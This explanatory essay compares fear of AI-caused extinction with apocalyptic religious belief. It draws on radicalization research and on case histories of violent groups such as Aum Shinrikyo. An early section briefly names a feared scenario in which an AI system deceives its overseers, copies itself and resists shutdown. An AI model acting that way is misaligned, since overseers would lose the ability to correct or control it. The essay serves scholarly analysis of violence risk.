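# When belief in imminent catastrophe leads to violence, and how far the research applies to fear of AI

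## What is apocalyptic belief, and why compare fear of AI with it?

Apocalyptic belief is the belief that a catastrophe will soon end or transform the world or human life. It is very old, and most people who hold it harm nobody. A few have killed, including members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese movement that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. Terrorism researchers, psychologists and historians of religion have spent decades studying what distinguishes the few who become violent from the rest.

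Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reported on a criminal complaint alleging that, in April 2026, a 20-year-old man attacked the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the artificial intelligence (AI) company OpenAI, and then threatened to kill everyone at the company's headquarters. Commentators then began to ask whether the belief that AI will destroy humanity is dangerous in the way that some religious prophecies have been.

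### The vocabulary

Scholars of religion use a narrower term, millennialism, for the belief in an imminent passage to collective salvation. In the classic account by Norman Cohn, a historian of medieval Europe's revolutionary sects, supernatural powers bring about this salvation soon and suddenly, and the faithful enjoy a perfect life together on earth. Some newer movements instead expected salvation in heaven or on another planet, and some relied on extraterrestrials rather than God. Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, therefore requires only a divine or superhuman agent, which may act alone or with human help.

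Catastrophic millennialists believe that disaster will come before the perfect society. The most committed Branch Davidians of Texas, for example, expect their dead leader, David Koresh, to return and destroy evil. Progressive millennialists believe that people can build the perfect society themselves by following a superhuman plan, as Protestants in the Social Gospel movement hoped to do by working for social justice.

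Radicalization has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Radicalization of opinion is movement towards beliefs that justify violence for a cause. For example, someone who used to sign petitions against a laboratory now says that its director deserves to die. Radicalization of action is movement towards taking part in illegal or violent acts. The petitioner may keep saying that the director deserves to die for decades without ever committing such an act.

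A risk factor is a trait or circumstance that is more common among people who become violent, but it need not cause the violence. For example, tobacco-stained fingers are more common among people with lung cancer, but washing off the stains does not lower the risk of cancer.

### What people who fear AI believe

AI doom belief is the belief that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. "Likely" is used loosely here to cover any degree of confidence, so the term includes people who put the chance at one in ten as well as people who are almost certain. Insiders call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several routes to disaster that the term can refer to. People might use AI to build weapons or cripple infrastructure. An AI system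 might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down. Or AI might begin to improve AI faster than anyone can follow, until its makers can no longer control the result.

The concern is strong inside the companies that build AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, giving a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. Many headlines left out Hubinger's caveat, which The State of AI included, that the risk from current models is low and the worry concerns future systems able to improve themselves. The Center for AI Safety's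 *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) led its next issue with the resignation and the attention it drew to AI risk.

Hubinger's figure was unusual mainly because so many people heard it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%, according to Axios. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a wider category than extinction. Altman and Amodei both signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) records a far higher estimate, 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

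The best evidence of how typical these people are of their field is a survey that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2025. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. A minority of very high answers raised the mean, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

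Critics object to the question itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that questions framed in this way promote the idea that AI threatens human existence. Grace's reply, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly addresses a different concern, that alarmed researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the concern about who took part, but a weaker one to Dietterich's objection, because a question that suggests an idea would also influence people new to the subject.

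Researchers answer very differently when the question is open-ended. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first, at about 11%. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud. Together they suggest that most AI researchers assign catastrophe some probability, but few organize their thinking around it. Familiarity also seems to matter, since Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned. This may be because studying the subject makes people worried, or because worried people choose to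 study it.

The share of the public that appears to fear AI catastrophe depends heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People can be concerned about a threat without thinking it likely, and polls that asked about likelihood found lower figures. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of 1,770 adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Among 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026, only 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

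That last poll also asked voters which issues mattered most to them, and their answers are better evidence of conviction than any of the headline numbers. Just 6% of the voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of the whole sample thought extinction likely without ranking AI as important, as Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Most of these people express the belief when a pollster asks, but it has not changed how they live or even how they vote.

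### The case for the comparison

Three months after the alleged attack on Altman's home, Jordyn Abrams, a terrorism researcher at George Washington University, published *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026). Abrams argues that people who expect an apocalypse will tolerate more risk, and then become readier to support or commit extreme acts against whatever threatens them. If the end is near, the ordinary rules of right and wrong may also seem suspended. Abrams points to the Islamic State, which used a vision of the last days to give its followers a sense of urgency, and to white supremacists who attack infrastructure to hasten the collapse of the present order.

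Three features of AI doom belief make it comparable to apocalyptic belief. The first is the scale of the stakes. If everyone will die, almost any other harm looks small by comparison, and a person who reasons by adding up lives can reach frightening conclusions. The second is urgency, since Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, well within the lifetime of most people who read it. The third is that believers can easily feel they know something their neighbours do not. The argument developed in a small group with its own vocabulary, and many people outside that group first heard it in September 2026. Founders of new religions have long drawn on the same feeling. The encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements* observes that belief in imminent destruction gives converts a strong reason to ignore the disapproval of family and society.

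AI also fits one part of the scholarly definition well. Wessinger's superhuman agent need not be a god, and a machine far more capable than any person would be literally superhuman. The category also doesn't require religion in the everyday sense. Wessinger and other scholars in the field count the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, as millennialists.

But a category that includes both the Khmer Rouge and the Social Gospel cannot predict much about violence by itself. Abrams offers examples but no measurements, and one figure in the article weakens its argument. In a 2022 poll, nearly 40% of Americans said that they were living in the end times. If that belief were the main cause of apocalyptic violence, such violence would be common. Surveys by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues have also found that people who hold such beliefs differ a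 good deal over how near the end is, who will cause it and whether anyone can prevent it.

### The case against it

The clearest difference is the source of the belief. A prophet claims a message from an unseen source, and nobody else can inspect it. Hubinger's estimate depends on premises about what future AI systems will be able to do and on the judgment that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligent one. Anyone can dispute those premises, and many researchers do. The estimate is still not a measurement. Grace, who has spent years collecting such estimates, calls them rough and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

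People who state their belief in catastrophe as a probability concede that they may be wrong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where researchers asked the audience for estimates both before and after. Asking twice treats the belief as open to revision, which is unusual for a prophecy. The mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%, which the researchers attribute partly to who chose to attend. But stating odds does not guarantee that people will change their minds when they should. An estimate of 99.9% leaves almost no room for correction, and a person can also stubbornly refuse to revise an estimate of 30%.

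Millennial movements typically reject the society around them, which is often hostile in return. People who worry about AI, by contrast, share their view with Nobel laureates, chief executives and most of the public, and they don't have to join a sect to hold it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, which found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast.

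Finally, in the standard forecast of AI doom everyone dies, including those who believe the forecast. The belief is therefore not millennialism by Wessinger's definition, which requires a group of the faithful who come through to something better. The closest religious belief is what Wessinger calls avertive apocalypticism, in which believers expect a catastrophe but think they can still prevent it, usually by prayer or moral reform and occasionally by violence.

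A person who is nearly sure that AI will cause human extinction within a few years holds an apocalyptic belief, whatever the quality of the evidence behind it. The term does not apply to someone who gives extinction a 5% chance at some unspecified time, because that person does not believe that the world will soon end. Most AI researchers who worry about extinction are much closer to this second position.

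### Geraci, and the question of truth

The best-known study of AI as a subject of apocalyptic belief predates the current alarm and concerns hope more than fear. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, examined popular books by technologists such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He argued that these writers had carried over the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses: a world divided between good and bad, discontent with life as it is, and the expectation of a new world in which the saved live on in perfected bodies. In the technologists' version, people gain perfected bodies by copying their minds into machines or virtual worlds.

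Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to all this, so Geraci's reading fits AI enthusiasts better than AI doom believers, who also expect superhuman machines but don't expect a good outcome. The two groups overlap. Altman has called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but he has also promised great benefits from it. The claim that AI doom belief offers no salvation is only partly true of people who expect either paradise or extinction.

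Comparing fear of AI with apocalyptic belief doesn't show whether the fear is justified, because a belief can resemble a prophecy and still be correct. In the late 1980s Elizabeth Clare Prophet, leader of the Church Universal and Triumphant, taught that nuclear war was coming and that the faithful could avert it by reciting prayers. Prayer was no defence against missiles, but the missiles existed, and physicists and generals who had never heard of her feared them for good reasons. Dismissing the danger because a sect believed in it would have been a mistake, as would dismissing AI risk because Geraci found an idea of heaven in Kurzweil's writing. Even when there is good evidence for a catastrophe, some people who believe in it may be violent.

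Researchers studying violence can therefore examine a believer's circumstances without deciding whether the forecast is true. Four possible risk factors are isolation, certainty, a perceived lack of options, and grievance. Isolation means losing the friends, relatives and colleagues who might talk a person out of a bad idea. Certainty means no longer doubting that the catastrophe will happen, or no longer doubting what would stop it. A perceived lack of options is the belief that voting, protest and persuasion have failed or cannot work in time. Grievance is a sense of having been wronged, with somebody to blame. Distrust that could feed grievance is widespread, as 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. Believing in AI doom does not entail any of the four factors. A person can think extinction more likely than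 not and still be close to family, have doubts, see voting as worthwhile and hold no grievance.

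## How many people with extreme beliefs turn to violence?

Very few people with extreme beliefs turn to violence. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) say that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. The two psychologists, who had earlier studied cases from 19th-century Russian revolutionaries to al-Qaeda, argue that radicalization of opinion and radicalization of action are psychologically different, and they describe each with its own pyramid.

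### The two pyramids

People at the base of the opinion pyramid do not care about a given political cause. Sympathizers, the next level up, believe in the cause but do not justify violence for it. Justifiers, above them, think violence in defence of the cause is acceptable. People at the top feel a personal moral obligation to take up violence.

The action pyramid starts with people who do nothing for the cause, whom McCauley and Moskalenko call inert. Activists work for the cause legally, radicals break the law for it, and terrorists break the law in ways that target civilians. Both pyramids narrow because each higher level has fewer people.

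Everyone has a place on both the opinion pyramid and the action pyramid, and a person can be high on one and low on the other. Someone who says for decades that a laboratory director deserves to die, but does nothing about it, is a justifier on the opinion pyramid and inert on the action pyramid. Someone who helps an armed group because a brother belongs to it may be high on the action pyramid while caring little about the cause. People can also skip levels as they move up or down.

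The 99% figure comes from comparing opinion polls with rough counts of militants. At least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain told pollsters that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that this represents about 50,000 adults in each country, of whom perhaps hundreds act. If 500 of the 50,000 acted, that would be 1%. In ProSocial World's *Extremist violence has its roots in morality not ideology*, McCauley gets the same ratio from different numbers, about 100,000 American Muslims who justify such attacks and fewer than 1,000 whom the authorities see as security threats.

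START's *Understanding political radicalization*, a summary from the terrorism research consortium through which the US government funded the work, uses this observation to justify the whole model. That is a lot to base on a rough estimate. Nobody followed the 50,000 to see what they did. Some of the militants may never have held the opinion the pollsters asked about, and someone the authorities regard as a threat has not necessarily attacked anyone. The polls are also small. One survey of American Muslims that several researchers have reused had 1,050 respondents, and 5% of that is about 50 people. A snapshot also can't show that people "never" act, since some of those who had done nothing might act later. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for even one justifier in ten to be violent.

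Psychologists have found similar gaps between thought and action outside terrorism. McCauley and Moskalenko cite research in which about 45% of college students reported suicidal thoughts, while only 5% ever attempted suicide. In another study, 91% of students reported homicidal thoughts. These comparisons are somewhat limited, because a passing thought of killing someone is much weaker than a settled belief that killing is right. They do show that thinking about an extreme act is not enough to make someone carry it out.

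### The staircase

Other researchers have treated belief as a step on the way to violence. The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam proposed the best-known version, the "staircase to terrorism", in 2005. People on the ground floor feel that they are treated unjustly and have less than they deserve. Some climb to the first floor, where they look for ways to improve their situation. On the second floor they turn their anger on those they blame, and on the third they adopt a morality that justifies terrorism. They join a terrorist group on the fourth floor. On the fifth, they come to see enemy civilians as less than human, and so as legitimate targets.

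Moghaddam's staircase narrows as it rises, so his model allows for nearly everyone stopping on the lower floors. He disagrees with McCauley and Moskalenko about how people reach the top. In his model, everyone who gets there has passed through every floor in the same order, so they always come to believe that terrorism is right before they join a terrorist group.

Case histories often contradict that order. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman, who traced the family and friendship links among 172 participants in anti-Western jihad, gave examples of people who took up the ideology only after joining a militant group through relatives or friends. Mohammed Hafez and Creighton Mullins also found no orderly progression in their 2015 review of research on Western jihadists. McCauley and Moskalenko add that the move from justifying terrorism to joining a terrorist group most needs explaining, yet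 it is just one more step in the staircase.

Moghaddam offered the staircase as a general framework for organizing what psychologists know and for directing new research, as Lygre (2009) describes in *Terrorisme*. It can be useful to researchers in this way without being a law. But anyone who uses it to judge how close a particular person is to violence needs the order of the floors to be right.

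Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021) object in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* that the pyramid model sorts people into levels without explaining why anyone moves between them. McCauley and Moskalenko list possible causes elsewhere, including personal grievance, love for someone already involved, the search for status, and a gradual slide from small illegal acts to larger ones. But the list is so long that an analyst can find an explanation for almost any attack after it has happened.

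The category of "radicals" is also very broad. It includes anyone who acts illegally for a cause, so it groups a protester who blocks a doorway with an arsonist who burns an empty building.

Lone actors, who attack without direction from a group, are a more serious difficulty. If nobody recruited or pressured the attacker, opinion may seem to have led directly to action. McCauley and Moskalenko accept that some lone actors challenge their model, particularly people with normal social ties whose sympathy for victims leads them to feel a duty to punish those responsible. They answer that such cases are rare and that people often hold an opinion for a long time without acting on it. Humam al-Balawi, for example, wrote jihadist posts for months but did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan, which gave him an opportunity. He later carried out a suicide attack on a CIA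 base in Afghanistan.

### What predicts attitudes, and what predicts violence

If most people with radical opinions never act, something else must distinguish those who do. Wolfowicz and colleagues made the broadest attempt to identify it. They gathered 127 studies, containing 206 separate samples from 20 mostly Western countries, and extracted more than 1,300 results. For each factor that at least two samples had measured, they ran a meta-analysis, which statistically pools results from different studies. They did this for three outcomes: attitudes that support political violence, stated intentions to take part in it, and actual violent behaviour.

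Wolfowicz and colleagues measure relationships with the correlation coefficient, *r*. It is 0 when two things are unrelated, 1 when they rise together perfectly, and negative when one falls as the other rises. They call a correlation below .10 very small, one from .10 to .30 small, one from .30 to .50 moderate, and anything higher large. The table gives some of their results. A dash means they had no pooled estimate, and an asterisk marks an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

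| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier imprisonment | – | – | .63 |
| Being male | .10 | .10 | .39 |
| Recent job loss | – | – | .37 |
| Criminal record | .29 | – | .35 |
| Radical attitudes | – | .48 | .30 |
| Deviant or radical peers | .17 | – | .30 |
| Low self-control | .25 | – | .28 |
| Anger | .14 | .40 | .20* |
| Thrill-seeking | .31 | – | .19 |
| Unemployment | .05 | .06* | .19 |
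| Religious conversion | .15 | .15 | .01* |
| Belief in own group's superiority | .34 | .37 | – |
| Perceived threat to own group's survival | .35 | .26 | – |

The factors most closely related to violent behaviour include time in prison, a criminal record, law-breaking friends and poor self-control, all of which are familiar from research on ordinary crime. Being male or unemployed is only weakly related to people's views on political violence, but more strongly related to whether they commit it. Religious converts are slightly more likely to hold radical attitudes and intentions, but Wolfowicz and colleagues found no relationship between conversion and behaviour. Anger is moderately related to what people say they would do, but its relationship with what they have done is uncertain.

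The exact ranking is less certain than the general pattern. The figures for imprisonment and job loss each come from only two samples. The estimate for a criminal record could plausibly be as low as .10 or as high as .56. When Wolfowicz and colleagues removed a single study, the correlation for peers fell from .30 to .18.

The dashes in the last column mark gaps in the research. Researchers have often asked whether people who think their group superior, or who feel that another group threatens its survival, approve of violence, but too few have checked whether such people commit it. The review contains estimates for about 100 factors in relation to attitudes, 45 for intentions and only 33 for behaviour. So for many beliefs, "predicts only attitudes" means that nobody has properly tested whether they also predict intentions or behaviour.

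Radical attitudes have a correlation of .30 with behaviour, based on 11 results, which is among the higher figures in the last column. This finding and the claim that opinion hardly matters can both be true, because people who justify violence may be much more likely than others to commit it while nearly all of them remain harmless. Similarly, smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer, but most smokers never develop it. If so, screening for the opinion would mostly flag harmless people.

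The review also helps assess whether legal activism is a stage on the way to violence, which matters to any protest movement. In 2009, Moskalenko and McCauley found that willingness to take legal action and willingness to take illegal, violent action are separate dimensions. Wolfowicz and colleagues found a correlation of .44 between the two, so they are distinct but related. The correlation cannot show that one leads to the other, and it may exist simply because people who care intensely about a cause score higher on both.

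### Support for terrorism in 65 countries

A more recent study looked only at attitudes. Mohsen Joshanloo of Keimyung University in South Korea analysed World Values Survey answers from 91,659 people in 65 countries, who rated on a 10-point scale how justifiable terrorism is "as a political, ideological or religious means" (Dolan, 2025, *AI roots out three key predictors of terrorism support*).

Joshanloo used a machine-learning method called a random forest to find which of 360 other survey variables best predicted the answer. The method builds hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts respondents by their other answers, and combines the results. The final model used 271 variables and explained about 64% of the variation in how people rated terrorism.

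Three kinds of attitude best predicted how justifiable people found terrorism. Those who found it more justifiable were also more willing to excuse other violence, such as a man beating his wife. They were more tolerant of dishonesty, including bribery, theft and cheating on taxes. They were also more supportive of rule by religious authorities and less supportive of free elections. Joshanloo concludes that support for terrorism is part of a broader outlook that is not confined to any one religion or region.

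Part of this result may come from how people answer surveys. Respondents to the World Values Survey rate terrorism, bribery, wife-beating and casual sex on the same scale of justifiability, and some choose higher numbers whatever the question. This would help explain the odd finding that people who excused terrorism and favoured religious rule were also more permissive about casual sex and homosexuality.

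Even without that problem, 64% would measure only how well some survey answers predict another, not whether the program can identify terrorists. The question does not specify a cause or target, and people risk nothing by answering it. Joshanloo warns that the study does not examine engagement in terrorism. It also left out group grievances and exposure to extremist propaganda, which the survey did not cover.

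### Missing comparisons and missing behaviour

Many studies of terrorism begin with known attackers and look for what they have in common. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross and Laura Grossman examined 117 jihadists from the United States and Britain and found that political grievance was the strongest common factor. They recognized that many peaceful Muslims might share the same grievances. Without a comparison group, a researcher cannot tell whether a trait distinguishes attackers or is common in the population they come from.

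A profile of attackers alone can't show whether unemployment is linked to terrorism, because it doesn't include the employment rate among everyone else. The economist Claude Berrebi compared Palestinian terrorists with the general population and found that 90% of the terrorists were in full-time work, against 60% of the population. Studies elsewhere have found that terrorists were more likely than other people to be unemployed, which is why the pooled figure for unemployment in the table is still positive.

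Comparing terrorists with the general public mixes the question of why people join a radical cause with the question of why some of them become violent. Comparing them with nonviolent radicals isolates the second question. Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King did this in 2010 with 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda and 28 nonviolent Muslim radicals from the same five countries. Both groups distrusted the government, hated Western foreign policy and felt to some degree excluded from society, and many in both had gone through an identity crisis. The nonviolent radicals were more likely to have jobs, to have studied at university and to have taken part in political protest.

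That study is small, and it used court records and news reports for the terrorists but interviews for most of the radicals, so some of the differences between the two groups may come from the sources. It is still more informative than a list of what attackers have in common. Distrust and anger at foreign policy would appear on any such list, but in this study they did not distinguish the violent from the nonviolent.

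Wolfowicz and colleagues avoided the first problem by excluding samples made up only of terrorists, but they still faced the second, a shortage of research on behaviour. Of their 206 samples, 108 measured only attitudes and 61 only intentions. Just 22 included violent behaviour, and in nine or ten of those, researchers relied on people's own reports of what they had done.

Researchers have good reason to study intentions, since terrorists are rare and harder to recruit for a study than students. But saying that one would fight for a cause, whether in a questionnaire or an experiment, carries no risk of prison or death, so the results can mislead about which factors matter. Identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that a threat to the group feels like a threat to oneself, had the highest correlation with intentions in the review, at .52. That figure comes from three samples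 totalling 650 people, and there is no matching estimate for behaviour.

In 186 of the 206 samples, researchers also could not tell whether an attitude came before the violence or after it, because they measured everything at one time. Someone who has already joined an armed group has a reason to adopt beliefs that justify joining.

### The gap among people who fear AI

The 27% of American registered voters who think humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI amount to tens of millions of people. There are only a handful of alleged attackers, and not all of them seem to have been worried about extinction. Investigators say the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. But when someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre a few days earlier, the note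 left there read only "No Data Centers". Even if courts confirm every allegation and several more cases come to light, fewer than one believer in a million will have attacked anyone.

This ratio and the 99% finding describe different groups, so the ratio is not a stronger version of that finding. McCauley and Moskalenko counted people who justify violence. Most people with AI doom beliefs are, at most, sympathizers on the opinion pyramid, and those who think about AI only when a pollster asks are closer to neutral. A better ratio would compare the number of alleged attackers with the number of people who think violence to stop AI is justified, but nobody knows the second number. No survey published since 2025 appears to ask people worried about AI whether they would support or use violence.

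The research on risk factors offers only indirect guidance on fear of AI, because none of the samples that Wolfowicz and colleagues describe concerned it. Their search for studies ended in March 2020. They found that most factors work in much the same way across Islamist, right-wing and left-wing causes, which is some reason to expect the same of a new cause. But they had enough data to make that comparison for only four of the factors related to behaviour. If the pattern does hold, a criminal record or violent friends would predict a person's risk of violence better than how likely they think extinction is.

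Fear by itself looks like a poor predictor of radical attitudes. General anxiety had a correlation of only .04 with them, and depression had none. The review's closest measure to fear of extinction is perceived threat to a group's survival, which had a correlation of .35 with radical attitudes. That measure concerns a threat from a powerful rival group of people. It would fit someone who believes the staff of AI companies are knowingly endangering everyone else, but not someone who fears a technical accident.

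A useful survey would ask people who fear AI catastrophe and people who do not the same questions about violence, since Joshanloo's results suggest that some respondents will excuse violence for almost any cause. It would also have to guard against careless answers. In a poll of 3,008 voters, 27% is about 800 people, so if eight of them ticked the wrong box, it would look like 1% support for violence. Projected onto 40 million believers, that would be 400,000 apparent supporters.

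## Which apocalyptic groups have turned violent, and what set them apart?

Most research on risk factors compares individuals, but some of the deadliest apocalyptic violence came from groups, and many of their members had led ordinary lives before joining. Between 1978 and 2000, roughly 1,900 people died in violence involving six such groups: Peoples Temple in Guyana, the Branch Davidians in Texas, the Solar Temple in Switzerland, Canada and France, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, Heaven's Gate in California, and the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God in Uganda.

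### Wessinger's three types

In *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, Wessinger (2000) sorts groups like these by who started the violence and why. She starts with a group's "ultimate concern", the goal that matters most to its members. For Aum Shinrikyo this was a Buddhist kingdom on earth, and for Peoples Temple it was keeping the community together.

An assaulted group is one that outsiders attack because they think it is dangerous. Wessinger's main example is the Branch Davidians. Federal agents raided their home near Waco in 1993.

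Members of a fragile group start the violence themselves because they believe their goal is failing and want to save it. The group is usually strained by its own weaknesses, such as a promise its leader cannot keep, and its members also feel persecuted by outsiders. They may attack those outsiders, kill members who want to leave, or kill themselves, believing they will reach salvation elsewhere.

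A revolutionary group has beliefs that call for violence. Many apocalyptic believers expect God to destroy the wicked without human help, so the test is whether members think they must do the fighting themselves. The Montana Freemen, an armed white supremacist group, believed they had to fight, yet they came out peacefully after an 81-day standoff with the FBI in 1996. Revolutionary movements have killed the most people when they controlled a state. In a later essay, Wessinger counts Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about 30 million people starved, as one of these movements.

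A group can fit more than one type and can move between them. Aum Shinrikyo planned to overthrow the Japanese government, but Wessinger classes it as fragile because its members killed mainly to protect a failing goal. She also thinks the Branch Davidians probably changed from an assaulted group to a fragile one in the last 18 minutes before fire destroyed their home. This flexibility suits the history but makes the typology less useful for prediction, because deciding between "fragile" and "revolutionary" requires knowing why people killed, and an observer rarely knows that until afterwards.

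### Is the cause outside the group or inside it?

Some sociologists attribute the violence mainly to conflict with outsiders. Hall (2001), in *Religion and Violence*, describes a sequence that he and two colleagues worked out from several of these cases. Former members and worried relatives campaign against a group and win over reporters, then government officials. Once these opponents can credibly threaten the group, believers become more likely to attack them, and then to kill themselves rather than submit. Hall argues that apocalyptic belief alone does not explain extreme violence, because the violence grows out of the escalating conflict.

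David Bromley, another sociologist, takes a similar view. In *Cults, Religion, and Violence*, he and Melton point out that new religious movements challenge the existing order and have few allies, so the authorities can easily act against them and conflict is likely.

Walliss, in *Charisma, Volatility and Violence*, replies that outside opposition is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for violence. Walliss finds that internal problems alone probably account for the deaths in Heaven's Gate and in the Ugandan movement. Jehovah's Witnesses, whom Hall himself mentions, faced intimidation in the United States during the Second World War when other Americans questioned their patriotism, but they did not respond with violence.

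Walliss looks instead at the leader's authority. He draws on the German sociologist Max Weber, who argued that a charismatic prophet has power only while followers accept the prophet's claim to special gifts, so the prophet has to keep proving it. Walliss identifies three kinds of crisis that can undermine the claim, which are public rejection, exposure as a fraud, and illness. He does not think such a crisis is usually enough to cause violence. In most of his cases, it combined with real or imagined opposition to make the group fragile in Wessinger's sense.

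The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Walliss accepts that Hall's sequence describes Waco well, and Hall calls his model a heuristic for comparing cases and claims a close fit only for Waco and Peoples Temple. The categories also overlap, because a defector starts as an internal problem and may soon become an outside opponent. The useful question is which kind of pressure came first in a given group. Aum Shinrikyo is the best case for answering it because trials and police investigations uncovered so much of what its members did.

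### Aum Shinrikyo, step by step

Aum began in 1984 as a yoga and meditation class with 15 followers. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a partially sighted acupuncturist who had lost his herbal medicine business two years earlier for selling fake cures. He later took the name Shoko Asahara and claimed to be a fully enlightened Buddha whose prophecies could not be wrong.

Asahara's early message was fairly hopeful. He predicted a nuclear war between 1999 and 2003, but said Aum could prevent it by opening a centre in every country and training 30,000 renunciants, followers who gave up ordinary life for spiritual practice. By 1990 Aum had recruited less than 2% of that number. Wessinger sees this self-imposed target as a main source of Aum's fragility, because a supposedly infallible leader had staked the world's survival on something his followers could not achieve.

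Renunciants cut off their families, gave Aum everything they owned and lived in its communes. Members could advance through a series of initiations, many of which cost money. Walliss reports that members paid a million yen for a drink of Asahara's blood, and a million yen a month for a headset that was supposed to match their brainwaves to his. The discipline was also physically brutal, and members forced it on people who refused. Wessinger argues that these practices prepared members for worse violence, since people who had hurt a fellow believer for his own spiritual good had already accepted the main idea behind the later killings. Outside opposition does not explain the violence at this stage.

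The first death came in late 1988, when a member named Terayuki Majima died during a forced ascetic exercise. Aum was applying for legal recognition as a religion, so its leaders kept the death secret. Another member, Shuji Taguchi, knew about it and wanted to leave. In February 1989 members killed him on Asahara's instructions.

This sequence is the strongest evidence for the internal explanation. Relatives of members were already complaining, but they did not organize as the Aum Victims' Society until that October, months after Taguchi's murder. Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion whose work both Wessinger and Walliss draw on, argues that Aum's leaders then came to see ordinary criticism as an attack, because even a routine inquiry might uncover a murder.

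Asahara justified such killings with the word *poa*, a Tibetan Buddhist term that he misused. He taught that a guru could see when a person was going to accumulate more bad karma, and that killing this person on the guru's orders would send the victim to a higher world. Members who believed this could regard a murder as a kindness to the victim. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members, treated this idea of killing to heal as central to Aum.

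In November 1989 Aum members murdered three outsiders: the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto, his wife and their 14-month-old son. Sakamoto, who worked for the Victims' Society, had discovered that Kyoto University had never done the blood test that Aum advertised as showing that Asahara had unique DNA. Both theories help explain the murders. By then Aum faced all the kinds of opponents Hall describes: angry relatives, a lawyer, and a newspaper running a seven-part series called "Give Back My Child!" A lawsuit over false advertising would not threaten most organizations' existence, but it threatened Aum's because members believed that they could reach salvation only through Asahara, and proof that he had lied would have destroyed their reason to belong.

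Aum then ran 25 candidates in the general election of February 1990. They campaigned outside stations with followers wearing papier-mâché heads of Asahara. He had predicted that he would come first in his district, but received 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. All the other candidates lost too, and the press mocked them for months.

Soon afterwards Asahara gathered about 1,000 followers on a remote island and told them that Aum would no longer try to save everyone, only its own members, who would inherit the earth after Armageddon. Hundreds of reporters followed them there, and some asked whether they were planning mass suicide. Walliss treats the election as a crisis of authority, which seems right. Losing an election is not persecution, though the ridicule that followed must have made it easier for members to believe they were being persecuted.

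Work on weapons of mass destruction began in the same year. Asahara had promised Armageddon and his prophecies could not fail, so Aum's scientists set out to bring it about. Conflict with neighbours was also growing. In August 1990 villagers in Namino tried to block buses carrying Aum members, and the local government refused to register the members as residents. It later agreed to pay Aum 920 million yen to leave. Recruitment slumped after 1990, from 537 new renunciants between 1986 and 1990 to only 43 in 1991 and 1992.

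Aum's leaders invented some of the persecution that their followers feared. Asahara told followers that American aircraft were spraying their communes with poison gas, and Wessinger suspects that the story was partly a cover for leaks from Aum's laboratories. Such inventions are a problem for any theory that measures outside pressure by what believers say about it.

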